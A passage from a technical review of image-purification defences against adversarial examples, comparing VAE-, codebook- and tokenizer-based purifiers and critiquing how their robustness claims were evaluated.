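| MNIST, iterative FGSM | 0% | 72–86% | 87–89% | 92% |
| MNIST, C&W | under 1% | 19% | 90–91% | 91–93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 3–4% | 12–15% | 57–58% | 52–59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W | 5% | 16–17% | 68–69% | 79–81% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 3–4% | 19% | 30% | 33–34% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 10% | 16–40% | 28–38% | 32–36% |

On CIFAR-10, PuVAE's accuracy stayed between 32% and 36% whichever attack Hwang and colleagues used. Without PuVAE, the classifiers labelled 80% and 82% of clean images correctly. This uniformity across attacks suggests that the errors come mostly from poor reconstructions or wrong choices among the ten candidates, and less from the attack. The results tables don't give PuVAE's accuracy on clean images, so this explanation can't be confirmed from them.

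### Training on attacked images

Other purifiers learn from pairs, with an attacked image as the input and its clean original as the target. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, describe Defense-VAE, which changes the VAE objective to

average over z of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x_adv) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z|x_adv).

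The encoder now receives only the attacked image x_adv, and the decoder must produce the clean image x. This addresses the weakness of clean-only training because the encoder learns to handle inputs off the manifold.

As with adversarial training, the drawback is that the purifier learns to undo the perturbations in its training data. Matsumura and colleagues note that Defense-VAE is much less effective against attacks it was not trained on, such as C&W when it was trained only on FGSM. The adversarial images used for training also have to be generated by attacking a classifier, so the purifier may work better for that classifier than for others.

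The GAN-based purifier APE-GAN also learned from FGSM examples. Carlini and Wagner used their standard attack against the purifier and classifier together and fooled the system every time. On average, the purified images were about 35% further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. Purification also made faint lines in the perturbation more pronounced.

### Keeping the coarse codes and redrawing the fine ones

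Serez and colleagues avoid training a purifier at all by using existing generators with several levels of codes. For each level i, their method combines the code from the encoder with a fresh random draw:

z_i = (1 − a_i) · encoded_i + a_i · sampled_i.

The level keeps the information from the input at a_i = 0 and loses all of that information at a_i = 1. The simplest schedule raises a_i in equal steps from the coarsest level to the finest, so with four levels the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose that every encoded value is 2.0, every sampled value is −0.4, and the attack has shifted each encoded value by 1.

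| Level | a_i | Mixed code | Part of the attacker's shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coarsest) | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 4 (finest) | 1.00 | −0.4 | 0 |

The mixing weakens the attack most at the fine levels, so an attacker has to change the coarse codes while staying within a small pixel budget. The method relies on the encoder to make that difficult. If a barely visible change can shift a coarse code far, three quarters of that shift will survive the mixing.

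Serez and colleagues checked whether the order of the levels matters by trying 512 random sets of a_i on each of three tasks. The system tended to be more accurate when the values rose more consistently from coarse to fine, with correlations of 0.61 for recognising 100 people, 0.27 for classifying gender and 0.21 for classifying cars by type. They also used an automatic search to tune the values on FGSM images. For gender and cars, the search preserved a few intermediate levels instead of producing values that rose steadily. The tuned values for gender worked well against DeepFool but not against C&W, so even a handful of parameters can overfit to an attack.

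Large values of a_i also remove information that the classifier needs. In the identity and car tasks, Serez and colleagues capped a_i at 0.7 because higher values greatly reduced clean accuracy.

Their main tests used white-box DeepFool and C&W attacks in L2, with gradients averaged over up to 32 random draws (EOT). They compared four defences:

- their own method, with blurring or added noise beforehand where it helped
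- adversarial training with TRADES
- A-VAE, which shrinks the image to 32×32 pixels and rebuilds it, on the theory that attacks mostly alter local detail
- ND-VAE, which learns to remove perturbations from FGSM examples.

On gender, TRADES was very strong and the three purifiers performed about equally. ND-VAE was generally the best defence for identities and cars, with the multi-level method close behind. Under AutoAttack, TRADES failed on gender, while ND-VAE remained the best on identities and cars.

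Each test used only 100 images, so chance could shift a success rate by up to about ten percentage points, and small differences between the purifiers mean little. Serez and colleagues also chose the blurring, noise and mixing schedule based on results under the same kinds of attack, which may slightly favour their method. Still, ND-VAE's lead is some evidence for training on attacked images, since it was trained only on FGSM examples and held up comparatively well against stronger attacks. The multi-level method came close without any training for purification.

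### Attacks on the VAE itself

An attacker can disrupt a VAE without a classifier by searching for a small δ that maximises the difference between the original image x and the reconstruction of x + δ. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs this search with PGD on the VAE of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed codes. PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze add related, faint perturbations to pictures to stop others from editing or imitating them with such generators, and Nightshade uses related perturbations to poison a generator's training data.

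Lee and colleagues then use the attacked images to retrain the encoder. For each training image, they take ten PGD steps within an L∞ bound of 8/255 to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. They adjust the encoder so that the decoder recovers the clean image from the perturbed one. An extra term keeps the codes of clean images close to those of the original encoder, so that the rest of the image generator still works. The decoder stays fixed, and the retraining takes only 5,000 steps with 20 images each.

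Image quality on ImageNet improved by two of three measures, although adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy. The peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions rose from 23.5 to 24.5 decibels. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from that of real images, fell from 3.71 to 3.09. The third measure, based on the features of a neural network, became slightly worse. Lee and colleagues also report much greater resistance to Nightshade and to the protective patterns.

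They tested image generation and editing, not classification, so the benefit to a purifier is a reasonable guess. A steadier encoder would make it harder to shift the latent code with a small perturbation, but it would not correct a classifier that mislabels the decoder's output.

### Detecting what the purifier cannot repair

Matsumura and colleagues combine purification and detection, as MagNet does, but they look for attacks in the latent space. Their system, DSVDD-AE, assigns each class a fixed centre in that space and trains the encoder to place clean images near the centre of their class. An image's anomaly score is the squared distance from its latent code to the nearest centre, plus a tenth of its squared reconstruction error. The system flags the image if its score is higher than those of 90% of the training images. It reconstructs every image and passes the reconstruction to a ResNet-18.

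The table shows how the VAE version performed on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Matsumura and colleagues count a defence as successful if the system flags an attacked image or labels it correctly.

| Attack | Not flagged, labelled correctly | Flagged | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 68.26% | 11.08% | 79.34% |
| White-box, ignoring the detector | 0.18% | 30.10% | 30.28% |
| White-box, also lowering the anomaly score | 38.35% | 16.02% | 54.37% |

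Under the white-box attack, DSVDD-AE scored 30.28% and Defense-VAE scored 0.71%. Nearly all of this roughly 30-point improvement comes from DSVDD-AE's detector. The purifier restored the right label for fewer than one image in 500, no better than Defense-VAE. AdMVAE, an earlier purifier that rebuilds images from stored features of clean ones, scored 37.66% in the same comparison.

Because detections count as successes, a system that flagged every image would score 100%, so the success rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate. DSVDD-AE flagged 9.19% of clean images at this threshold. When Matsumura and colleagues raised the threshold so that it flagged only 0.97% of them, white-box defence success fell to 20.13%. Flags are also more useful to a website, which can reject a suspicious upload, than to a car, which still has to decide how to respond to a road sign.

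The last row of the table is odd, since an attacker who accounts for the detector should do at least as well as one who ignores it. Matsumura and colleagues interpret the higher success rate as a real trade-off, in which avoiding detection leaves less room to fool the classifier. The attack's design may explain it better. The attack adds the anomaly score to its objective with a fixed weight, so it can keep lowering the score after an image has passed the detector. The attack on MagNet dropped the detector term at that point and concentrated on causing misclassification. A similar attack on DSVDD-AE might find many images that avoid detection and still fool the classifier.

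The VAE version also samples its codes at random, which Matsumura and colleagues suggest disrupts the attacker's gradients. They describe attacking it with plain PGD, without EOT, so a stronger attack could well reduce the 30.28%. DSVDD-AE is not model-agnostic either, because they trained the ResNet-18 from scratch on the autoencoder's reconstructions.

### CARSO and a purifier that reads the classifier

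If the classifier has to change anyway, it can start out robust. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents CARSO, which builds a VAE-based purifier around an adversarially trained classifier. The purifier never receives the image. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the suspect image and record the activations of its internal layers.
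2. Compress these activations and give them to the decoder together with a random code.
3. Repeat the decoding with new random codes until there are eight reconstructions.
4. Run the same classifier on all eight and combine its outputs into one label.

The idea is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier's layers, so it shows more clearly in the activations than in the pixels. The purifier learns to reconstruct the clean originals from a mixture of clean images and images attacked with FGSM and PGD at half and full budget.

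The table compares CARSO with the same classifier on its own, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier was tested against standard AutoAttack, and CARSO against the version for randomised defences, which runs two forms of PGD with EOT on the whole system. TinyImageNet-200 is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Classifier alone, clean | Classifier alone, robust | CARSO, clean | CARSO, robust |
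|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 86.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 39.2% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.2% | 31.3% | 56.3% | 53.6% |

On CIFAR-10, CARSO gains 8.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 5.3 points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the paper's best listed result for adversarial training alone, which came from a classifier about four times as large.

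The gains on the harder datasets are suspiciously large. The attack lowered CARSO's accuracy by almost 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only 1.4 on CIFAR-100, where the classifier alone lost nearly 35. One would expect a bigger drop on CIFAR-100, because more classes give an attacker more wrong labels to aim for.

The rule for combining the eight outputs may be part of the explanation. CARSO makes the probability of class i proportional to

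exp( sum over the eight reconstructions of exp(score of class i) ).

Suppose the leading class scores 4 and the runner-up scores 2 on every reconstruction. The outer exponents then differ by 8 × (e⁴ − e²), or about 378, so the runner-up's probability is about e⁻³⁷⁸, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual classification loss then vanishes too, so an attack that follows it can stall. An attacker could avoid this problem by working with the exponents directly.

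The CARSO paper checks for gradient masking. Unlike many diffusion purifiers, CARSO allows exact gradients throughout, and the attack's built-in checks raised no warnings. At a budget of 0.95, which lets the attacker replace almost the whole image, accuracy fell below chance on all three datasets, so the gradients give the attack at least some useful information. This does not show that the attack is strong at 8/255, and the version of AutoAttack for random defences leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. The paper calls for a thorough study of why the combination rule helps so much.

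CARSO lacks most of the features that make a purifier convenient. It uses the internal layers of one classifier, so a new classifier needs a new purifier. Its training requires attacked images, and the classifier works best if it is also adversarially trained. Each prediction takes nine runs of the classifier, one to record the activations and eight to label the reconstructions. The designers attribute part of the lost clean accuracy to the VAE, whose decoder reconstructs complex images poorly. They chose a VAE because it is easy to differentiate and therefore easier to test.

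## Purifying with quantised latent codes

In a VAE, the code can take any value, so even a tiny shift in the encoder's output reaches the decoder. A quantised purifier rounds the code before decoding it. If a perturbation moves the code too little to change the rounded code, the decoder produces exactly the image it would have produced from the clean input, and the perturbation has no effect on any classifier behind the purifier. The defence therefore depends on how easily an attacker can change the rounded code, and on what the decoder produces when they succeed.

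### Rounding each number separately

Scalar quantisation rounds each number in the code on its own. Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*, allow each number only two values. Their purifier, LQ-VAE, encodes an image as 64 numbers and replaces each number z with

+1 if |z| ≤ 0.674, and −1 otherwise.

The VAE objective keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, half of which lies within 0.674 of zero, so both quantised values should occur about equally often. The decoder receives only 64 bits.

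LQ-VAE trains on clean images only. A penalty on the encoder's gradients pushes the encoder to shrink distances about tenfold, so a small change to the image makes an even smaller change to the code. Rounding the code blocks the gradient, which would stop the encoder from learning, so Kyatham and colleagues add a second decoder during training. This decoder receives a smoothed version of the rounded code, and the encoder learns from its errors.

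They support the design with a probability calculation for MNIST, where the L∞ budget is 0.3. They reason that if the encoder shrinks distances tenfold, a latent number moves by 0.03, which flips its bit with a probability of 1.9%. They give the chance of six flips among the 64 bits as about 0.12%, but this is the chance of exactly six. On the same assumptions, the chance that no bit flips is only about 29%.

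The figure of 0.03 is also too low, because it is based on the budget for one pixel rather than the length of the whole perturbation. Over 784 pixels, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of 8.4, so the latent vector can move by 0.84. Spread evenly over the 64 numbers, this is 0.105 each. A shift of that size would flip about four bits on average and leave all of them unchanged only 1% of the time. An attacker could flip more bits by concentrating the shift on numbers already close to a threshold. The encoder may also stretch distances more than intended, since a training penalty does not guarantee a limit.

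The MNIST measurements look better than this. About 90% of C&W examples flipped fewer than 6% of the bits, or at most three of the 64. However, the attacks were oblivious and used small perturbations.

Against oblivious attacks, LQ-VAE did slightly better than Defense-GAN and didn't need Defense-GAN's slow search. Its accuracy, averaged over several attacks and three classifiers, was 93.8% on MNIST and 77.4% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 91.5% and 71.7% for Defense-GAN. Accuracy was lower for larger perturbations, as one would expect from rounding. On MNIST, it was 97–98% under DeepFool and C&W, which make small changes, but 83–89% under FGSM at the full budget of 0.3.

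### Rounding to a codebook

Vector quantisation rounds several numbers together. The encoder outputs a series of vectors, and the quantiser replaces each vector z with the nearest entry in the codebook:

q(z) = e_k, where k is the entry that minimises ‖z − e_k‖.

A VQ-VAE is an autoencoder that represents an image as a list of numbers, usually called tokens, each identifying an entry in a codebook. The codebook divides the latent space into cells, one around each entry, and every vector in the same cell produces the same token.

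Training has to keep the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries close together. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), who purify radio signals with a VQ-VAE in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, add two terms to the reconstruction error:

commitment loss = sum of ‖z − frozen(e)‖²

codebook loss = sum of ‖frozen(z) − e‖²

Here e is the entry chosen for z, and "frozen" means that training treats the value as a constant. Both terms measure the same distance, but the commitment loss moves the encoder's vector towards the entry, while the codebook loss moves the entry towards the vector. The commitment loss should help robustness a little, because it draws the codes of clean images towards the entries and away from the edges of their cells, but it does not directly control where the encoder puts an attacked image.

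The encoder needs a gradient from the decoder during training, but rounding does not provide one. A common solution is the straight-through estimator, which makes the same approximation as BPDA with the identity function. Training a quantised purifier therefore usually requires an approximate gradient, which an attacker can also use.

### A boundary, worked through

Suppose the codebook has two entries, (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the encoder maps a clean image to (0.6, 0). The nearest entry is (0, 0). The boundary between the cells lies halfway between the entries, at a first coordinate of 1, so the code is 0.4 away from it. In general, the distance from a code z to the boundary between its own entry a and another entry b is

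( ‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖² ) / ( 2 ‖a − b‖ ),

which here is (1.96 − 0.36)/4 = 0.4.

If the encoder stretches distances at most fivefold, a perturbation of L2 length 0.05 moves the code by at most 0.25. The boundary is 0.4 away, so the decoder's input does not change. The same holds for any perturbation shorter than 0.4/5 = 0.08. A perturbation of length 0.1 may move the code by 0.5, to (1.1, 0). The nearest entry is then (2, 0), so the decoder's input jumps by 2. Without rounding, it would have moved by only 0.5.

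Rounding therefore absorbs small errors and enlarges those that cross a boundary. To protect a CIFAR-10 image at the usual budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, the encoder in this example would have to shrink distances to at most 0.23 times their original size.

A real image has many codes, and the output stays the same only if every code stays in its cell. If an image has 64 codes and each has an independent 1% chance of changing, the chance that none changes is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. An attacker will deliberately look for a perturbation that pushes several codes across boundaries at once.

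A crossing may be harmless, though. The jump in the example is large because the codebook has only two entries. In a codebook with thousands of entries, the neighbouring entry may be close by and decode to nearly the same picture.

### Does rounding make gradient attacks impossible?

As Kyatham and colleagues write, the gradient at the rounding step is either zero or undefined. This stops plain PGD but not BPDA, so they are wrong to conclude that a gradient-based attack on the defence is impossible.

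They tried BPDA themselves, with the substitute

(η² − z²) / (c + |η² − z²|), where η = 0.674.

When c is zero, this is exactly the rounding rule. A positive c turns the step into a slope, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. With c = 0.1, for example, a latent number of 0.6 gives 0.49 instead of 1, and the output falls steadily towards zero as the latent number approaches the threshold.

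The attack took a single FGSM step, and accuracy under it was 83.7% on MNIST and 57.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Under oblivious FGSM, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had been between 67% and 77%, depending on the classifier, so one approximate gradient step was enough to make the attack noticeably stronger. Gradient attacks on LQ-VAE are therefore possible, according to the paper's own results.

The same figures are weak evidence of robustness. An attack with many steps would probably do more damage. Kyatham and colleagues compare their 83.7% with the 55% that Defense-GAN kept under BPDA, but a better attack later reduced Defense-GAN to 3–5%. They also argue that LQ-VAE does not rely on gradient obfuscation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rounding makes gradient attacks impossible.

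### A quantised purifier for radio signals

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic provide a cleaner comparison between rounded and continuous codes. Their classifier identifies which of six modulations, or ways of encoding data in a radio wave, a signal uses. Each signal consists of 1,024 samples with two values per sample. The VQ-VAE reduces it to 64 tokens from a codebook of 128 entries, or 448 bits, about 146 times fewer than the original. It chooses each token at random, with nearer entries more likely, and an extra training term encourages equal use of all entries.

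They also trained a classifier that quantises its own internal features and has no decoder. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.1.

| System | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | – | about 33% |
| Continuous VAE in front of it | 84% | 54% |
| VQ-VAE in front of it | over 95% | over 95% |
| Classifier with built-in quantisation | over 90% | about 90% |

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report the VQ-VAE figure for small to medium perturbations in general. The VAE and the VQ-VAE have matching designs, so the large gap between them under PGD is good evidence that a quantised code removes more of an oblivious perturbation than a continuous one.

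Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call their attacks white-box, but for the VQ-VAE test they appear to have computed them on the bare classifier and then passed the attacked signals through the purifier. The test therefore doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows the purifier. They also don't describe using BPDA to handle the rounding of the codes or EOT to handle their random sampling.

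They also measured how much each attack changed the set of tokens, compared with the changes that random selection causes on its own. The VQ-VAE's tokens changed more than the quantised classifier's, yet the VQ-VAE protected accuracy slightly better. The number of changed tokens is evidently a poor predictor of how much damage an attack will do.

### Random quantisers and their certificates

A random quantiser can disrupt an attacker's gradients, and it can also lead to a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. This is possible when a small perturbation hardly changes the probabilities of the quantiser's outputs, because the classifier should then give nearly the same distribution of answers, whatever attack produced the perturbation.

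Dong and Mao (2023) build on this idea in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*. Their method quantises patches of pixels instead of a learned latent code, and it makes a new codebook for every image:

1. Cut the image into small square patches.
2. Add random noise to the patches and group them into k clusters. The cluster centres form the codebook.
3. Add fresh noise to each original patch and replace the patch with the nearest centre.

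A second version uses overlapping patches and takes a weighted average wherever they overlap. Both are model-agnostic and need no training.

The guarantee comes from earlier work on quantising single pixels. Let the margin be the gap between the probability of the true class and that of its closest rival, and let KL be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the quantiser's output distributions for the clean and attacked images. Define

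δ = ½ · margin² − KL.

If δ is not negative, the most frequent label over t random runs is correct with a probability of at least

1 − m · exp(−2tδ²),

where m is the number of classes. With ten classes, a margin of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.1, δ is 0.22, and 100 runs give the right label with a probability of at least 99.9%. The margin cannot exceed 1, so there is no guarantee for any image if the divergence is above 0.5.

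Certifying an image requires an upper bound on the divergence that holds for every perturbation within the budget. Dong and Mao instead estimated the divergence numerically for particular attacked images, so their results do not certify any particular accuracy. They fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to 10,000 sampled codebooks per image, and report that the results depended heavily on the number of components in the mixture. Their estimates suggest that patches resist large perturbations better than single pixels do, but small perturbations less well.

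On CIFAR-10, the version with overlapping 4×4 patches had 77.6% accuracy on clean images, 68.0% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 62.0% at 16/255. Three forms of adversarial training had 47–59% at 8/255 and 22–32% at 16/255. When Dong and Mao retrained the classifier on quantised images of house numbers, accuracy at 16/255 reached 81.5%.

Doubling the budget had suspiciously little effect. Dong and Mao describe no attack with BPDA or EOT, so the results may be due in large part to gradient masking.

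### Attacking the embedding before it is rounded

Quantised autoencoders have also become common as image tokenizers in models that handle both text and images. An image tokenizer turns a picture into tokens that a language model can process like words. Researchers have therefore begun to attack these tokenizers directly.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoid the rounding step altogether. Let h_i(x) be the encoder's i-th vector for image x before the quantiser rounds it. Their attack searches for the perturbation δ that maximises

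sum over i of ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖²

within the budget. The encoder up to this point is an ordinary network with exact gradients. The attacker needs no labels, no access to the codebook and no knowledge of what the tokens are for. The idea is simply to move the vectors so far that they round to very different entries.

This was often nearly as effective as an attack on the whole system. UniTok, one of the tokenizers they tested, can classify images by comparing their features with those of text. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the label-free attack at 2/255 reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 7.1%. AutoAttack, with the straight-through estimator in place of the rounding, reduced it to zero. On ImageNet, both attacks reduced accuracy from 67.3% to zero at the same budget.

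Most of these tests classify the tokens without decoding them, so they are only indirect evidence about purifiers. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues did decode some attacked images. When they moved an image's vectors towards those of another image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, UniTok's decoder produced a picture with visible features of the other image, and the classifier mislabelled it. When they attacked the token classifier instead, the decoded picture still resembled the original and was labelled correctly.

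The second result resembles a purifier stopping an oblivious attack, because the attack on the token classifier did not account for the decoder. These results are examples rather than measured success rates, and they do not include an attack on the decoder and classifier together.

Their remedy is to train the encoder adversarially. During training, the label-free attack perturbs each image, and the encoder learns to map the perturbed image to the vectors that the original encoder produced for the clean one. The codebook, the decoder and any later model are unchanged. The table shows UniTok's ImageNet accuracy when AutoAttack targets the whole classifier.

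| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 barely reduces clean accuracy and gives moderate protection against very small perturbations. As the training budget grows, clean accuracy falls quickly, and beyond 12/255 robust accuracy falls too.

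The method would suit a purifier because it needs no labels and no particular classifier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared it with training a different tokenizer, TiTok, jointly with an Imagenette classifier. Joint training kept 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette under perturbations of 2/255, while the label-free encoder kept 64.4%. On a retrieval task that neither was trained for, however, clean accuracy was 31.8% with the jointly trained tokenizer and 58.0% with the label-free one.

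The gains come from making the encoder more stable, not from rounding. The untrained tokenizers round their vectors too, and had almost no robustness.

### A changed token and a changed picture

In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) tested the system f(g(x)) itself. They encoded chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images as tokens, decoded the tokens and passed the resulting images to a classifier. They call this the reconstruction path. They also trained a simple classifier on the quantised features, without decoding them, and call this the token path.

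They compared three attacks. The supervised attack uses the diagnosis label and follows gradients through the encoder, quantiser, decoder and classifier. The other two use no labels and push each vector towards the nearest cell boundary. One stops pushing a vector once its token has changed, while the other continues. Comparing these two separates the effect of changing a token from that of moving the vector further.

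The table gives results for the reconstruction path, averaged over the three datasets, with the share of changed tokens in brackets. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every pair wrongly. The budget is 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals 1/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. FSQ rounds each latent number to fixed levels, so it uses scalar quantisation, while the other three tokenizers have learned codebooks.

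| Tokenizer | Clean | Supervised attack | Stops at the boundary | Keeps pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 (85%) | 0.940 (97%) | 0.901 (98%) |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 (81%) | 0.951 (99%) | 0.923 (99%) |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 (83%) | 0.939 (99%) | 0.921 (99%) |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 (44%) | 0.842 (97%) | 0.850 (81%) |

The supervised attack settles the question raised by the 2019 claim. With either kind of rounding, a gradient attack defeated the system almost completely at an eighth of the usual budget. Loughzali and colleagues used only 256 images per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, but sampling error cannot explain an effect this large.

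The attack that stops at the boundary changed nearly every token but did almost no harm. As in the harmless crossing described earlier, each vector moved into a neighbouring cell, so the decoder received a similar codebook entry. The quantiser discards how far a vector has moved within its new cell, but a vector that moves further can land in a cell with a more distant entry.

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that harm depends on how far the vectors move, not on whether the tokens change. The clearest evidence comes from the token path. For MedITok, the attack that keeps pushing moved the vectors 2.3 times as far as the attack that stops, and AUC fell to 0.239, compared with 0.868 under the attack that stops. The same pattern appeared when a medical language model answered questions about images encoded by MedITok. At 8/255, both attacks changed all the tokens, but the model answered 98%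 of simple questions correctly under the attack that stops and 1% under the attack that keeps pushing.

Distance explains less about the reconstruction path. At 2/255, the attack that keeps pushing did little harm there, while the supervised attack changed fewer tokens and did far more damage. A purifier's success depends on which codebook entries the new tokens refer to and how the classifier reacts to the image decoded from them. A supervised attack selects its changes for their effect on the classifier. At larger budgets, distance alone can also ruin the image. On retinal photographs at 8/255, MedITok's reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.6 decibels under the attack that stops and 16.3 decibels under the attack that keeps pushing.

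### Why the defences for these tokenizers failed

Loughzali and colleagues also adapted the remedy of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, training the encoder to give clean and attacked images the same tokens. With this training, the average AUC was between 0.800 and 0.915 against the kind of attack used in training. On the three tokenizers with learned codebooks, the AUC fell to about zero under BPDA against the whole system and under a C&W attack. Training the decoder to produce realistic images from attacked tokens failed under BPDA in the same way.

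This result is much less favourable to the remedy than the original results, but the two experiments differ. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained on ImageNet and computed new attacks throughout training, while Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images with attacks computed in advance. The result from Loughzali and colleagues shows that a small amount of this training is not enough to protect a purifier, but leaves open how well a full version would work.

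They also tested a random quantiser with a certificate. It adds noise at the rounding step, rounds several times and takes a majority vote. At 8/255, it kept between 73% and 94% of the clean AUC under the two label-free attacks, but the supervised attack reduced AUC to 0.000 for every tokenizer.

A classifier can fail completely despite its certificates because each certificate covers only changes within its radius. The noise is added after the encoder, so the guarantee presumably applies to small changes in the latent vectors, and a small change in the pixels can move those vectors much further. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. With FSQ, at least 98% of the X-rays and retinal photographs received a certificate, but accuracy was exactly 50%, which is chance on these balanced datasets.

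### Codebook size

The number of entries in the codebook controls how finely a purifier rounds. With fewer entries, the cells are larger, so a perturbation is less likely to move a latent code into a different cell, but the decoder also receives less detail. The simplest case is a single value between 0 and 1 that a quantiser rounds to evenly spaced levels. The table shows what an attacker can do with a budget of 5/255.

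| Levels | Largest rounding error | Values the attacker can push across a boundary | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 27% | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 59% | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.016 | 98% | 0.031 |

Rounding to fewer levels makes errors rarer but larger. With 4 levels, the perturbation can't push most values across a rounding boundary, but a value that does cross changes the output by more than 12 times the perturbation budget. With 32 levels, almost any value can cross, but the output then changes by only about 1.6 times the budget.

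In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn by trial and error to play games or control simulated robots. They round each input value to an entry in its own small codebook and train the agent on the rounded inputs. Agents with small codebooks generally resisted attacks better, but very small codebooks hurt normal performance, and codebooks with 32 entries gave little protection.

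An agent with four entries scored 33.5 in the game Freeway without an attack and 28.1 under PGD at 5/255, while an ordinary agent fell from 33.9 to 0. But in Pong at 10/255, an agent with four entries dropped from 21.0 to −20.3, almost as low as the ordinary agent's −21.0. Luu and colleagues quantise raw inputs, so their results show how rounding behaves but give little evidence of how an encoder would respond.

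Dong and Mao found a similar trade-off, but it was weaker with larger patches. The table gives some of their results for house numbers under 20-step PGD. The earlier doubts about gradient masking also apply to these figures.

| What the quantiser rounds | Entries | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 2 | 83.6% | 47.3% | 29.2% |
| Single pixels | 8 | 93.5% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
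| Overlapping 4×4 patches | 2 | 77.1% | 57.3% | 48.9% |
| Overlapping 4×4 patches | 4 | 88.8% | 57.7% | 41.2% |
| Overlapping 4×4 patches | 8 | 91.5% | 48.0% | 25.8% |

With patches, enlarging the codebook from two entries to four raised clean accuracy by almost 12 points and left accuracy under attack at 8/255 about the same. Evidently, a codebook can be so small that the classifier no longer recognises the picture, which makes it useless even under attack. In the radio experiments, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic similarly found that, of codebooks with 64 to 256 entries, those with at least 128 generally gave better accuracy with and without an attack.

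Codebook size is only one part of how much a quantised code can hold. The limit in bits is

number of tokens × log₂(number of entries).

The total number of bits grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but doubling the number of codebook entries adds only one bit per token. In the radio experiments, the encoder's output had a fixed size, so longer entries meant fewer tokens. A codebook of 256 long entries allowed 64 tokens and 512 bits, while one of 64 short entries allowed 512 tokens and 3,072 bits. The smaller codebook therefore preserved up to six times as much information.

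Severely limiting the size of the latent code does not by itself make a purifier robust. TiTok reduces a 256×256 colour image to 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. This amounts to 1,664 bits, or about one bit for every 118 colour values. Yet the accuracy of a model that takes these tokens as input still fell from 93.6% to 2.6% on Imagenette under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255. As with a VAE, a code too short to store the perturbation can still represent an object of the wrong class.

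## What reconstruction costs in clean accuracy

A short code leaves out some of the information in every image, attacked or not, so most purifiers make the classifier less accurate on clean images. Learned image codecs are well suited to studying this loss of accuracy because some let the user adjust how the decoder fills in what the code left out.

### Where the errors come from

The encoder discards some of the image's detail. If the latent code omits the wing pattern that distinguishes two species of bird, no later step can recover it. In general, the purified image g(x) carries no more information about the true class than the original x does, so the best possible classifier for purified images can be no more accurate than the best possible classifier for the originals.

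Other errors come from artefacts, such as blur, ringing around edges or repetitive texture, that were absent from the classifier's training data. Retraining the classifier on reconstructions can correct some of these errors, but the purifier is then no longer model-agnostic.

The decoder may also produce a convincing picture of the wrong class. This is most likely when the latent code is ambiguous and the decoder has learned to generate only typical examples, as in PuVAE. The classifier then labels the reconstruction correctly, but the label is wrong for the original image.

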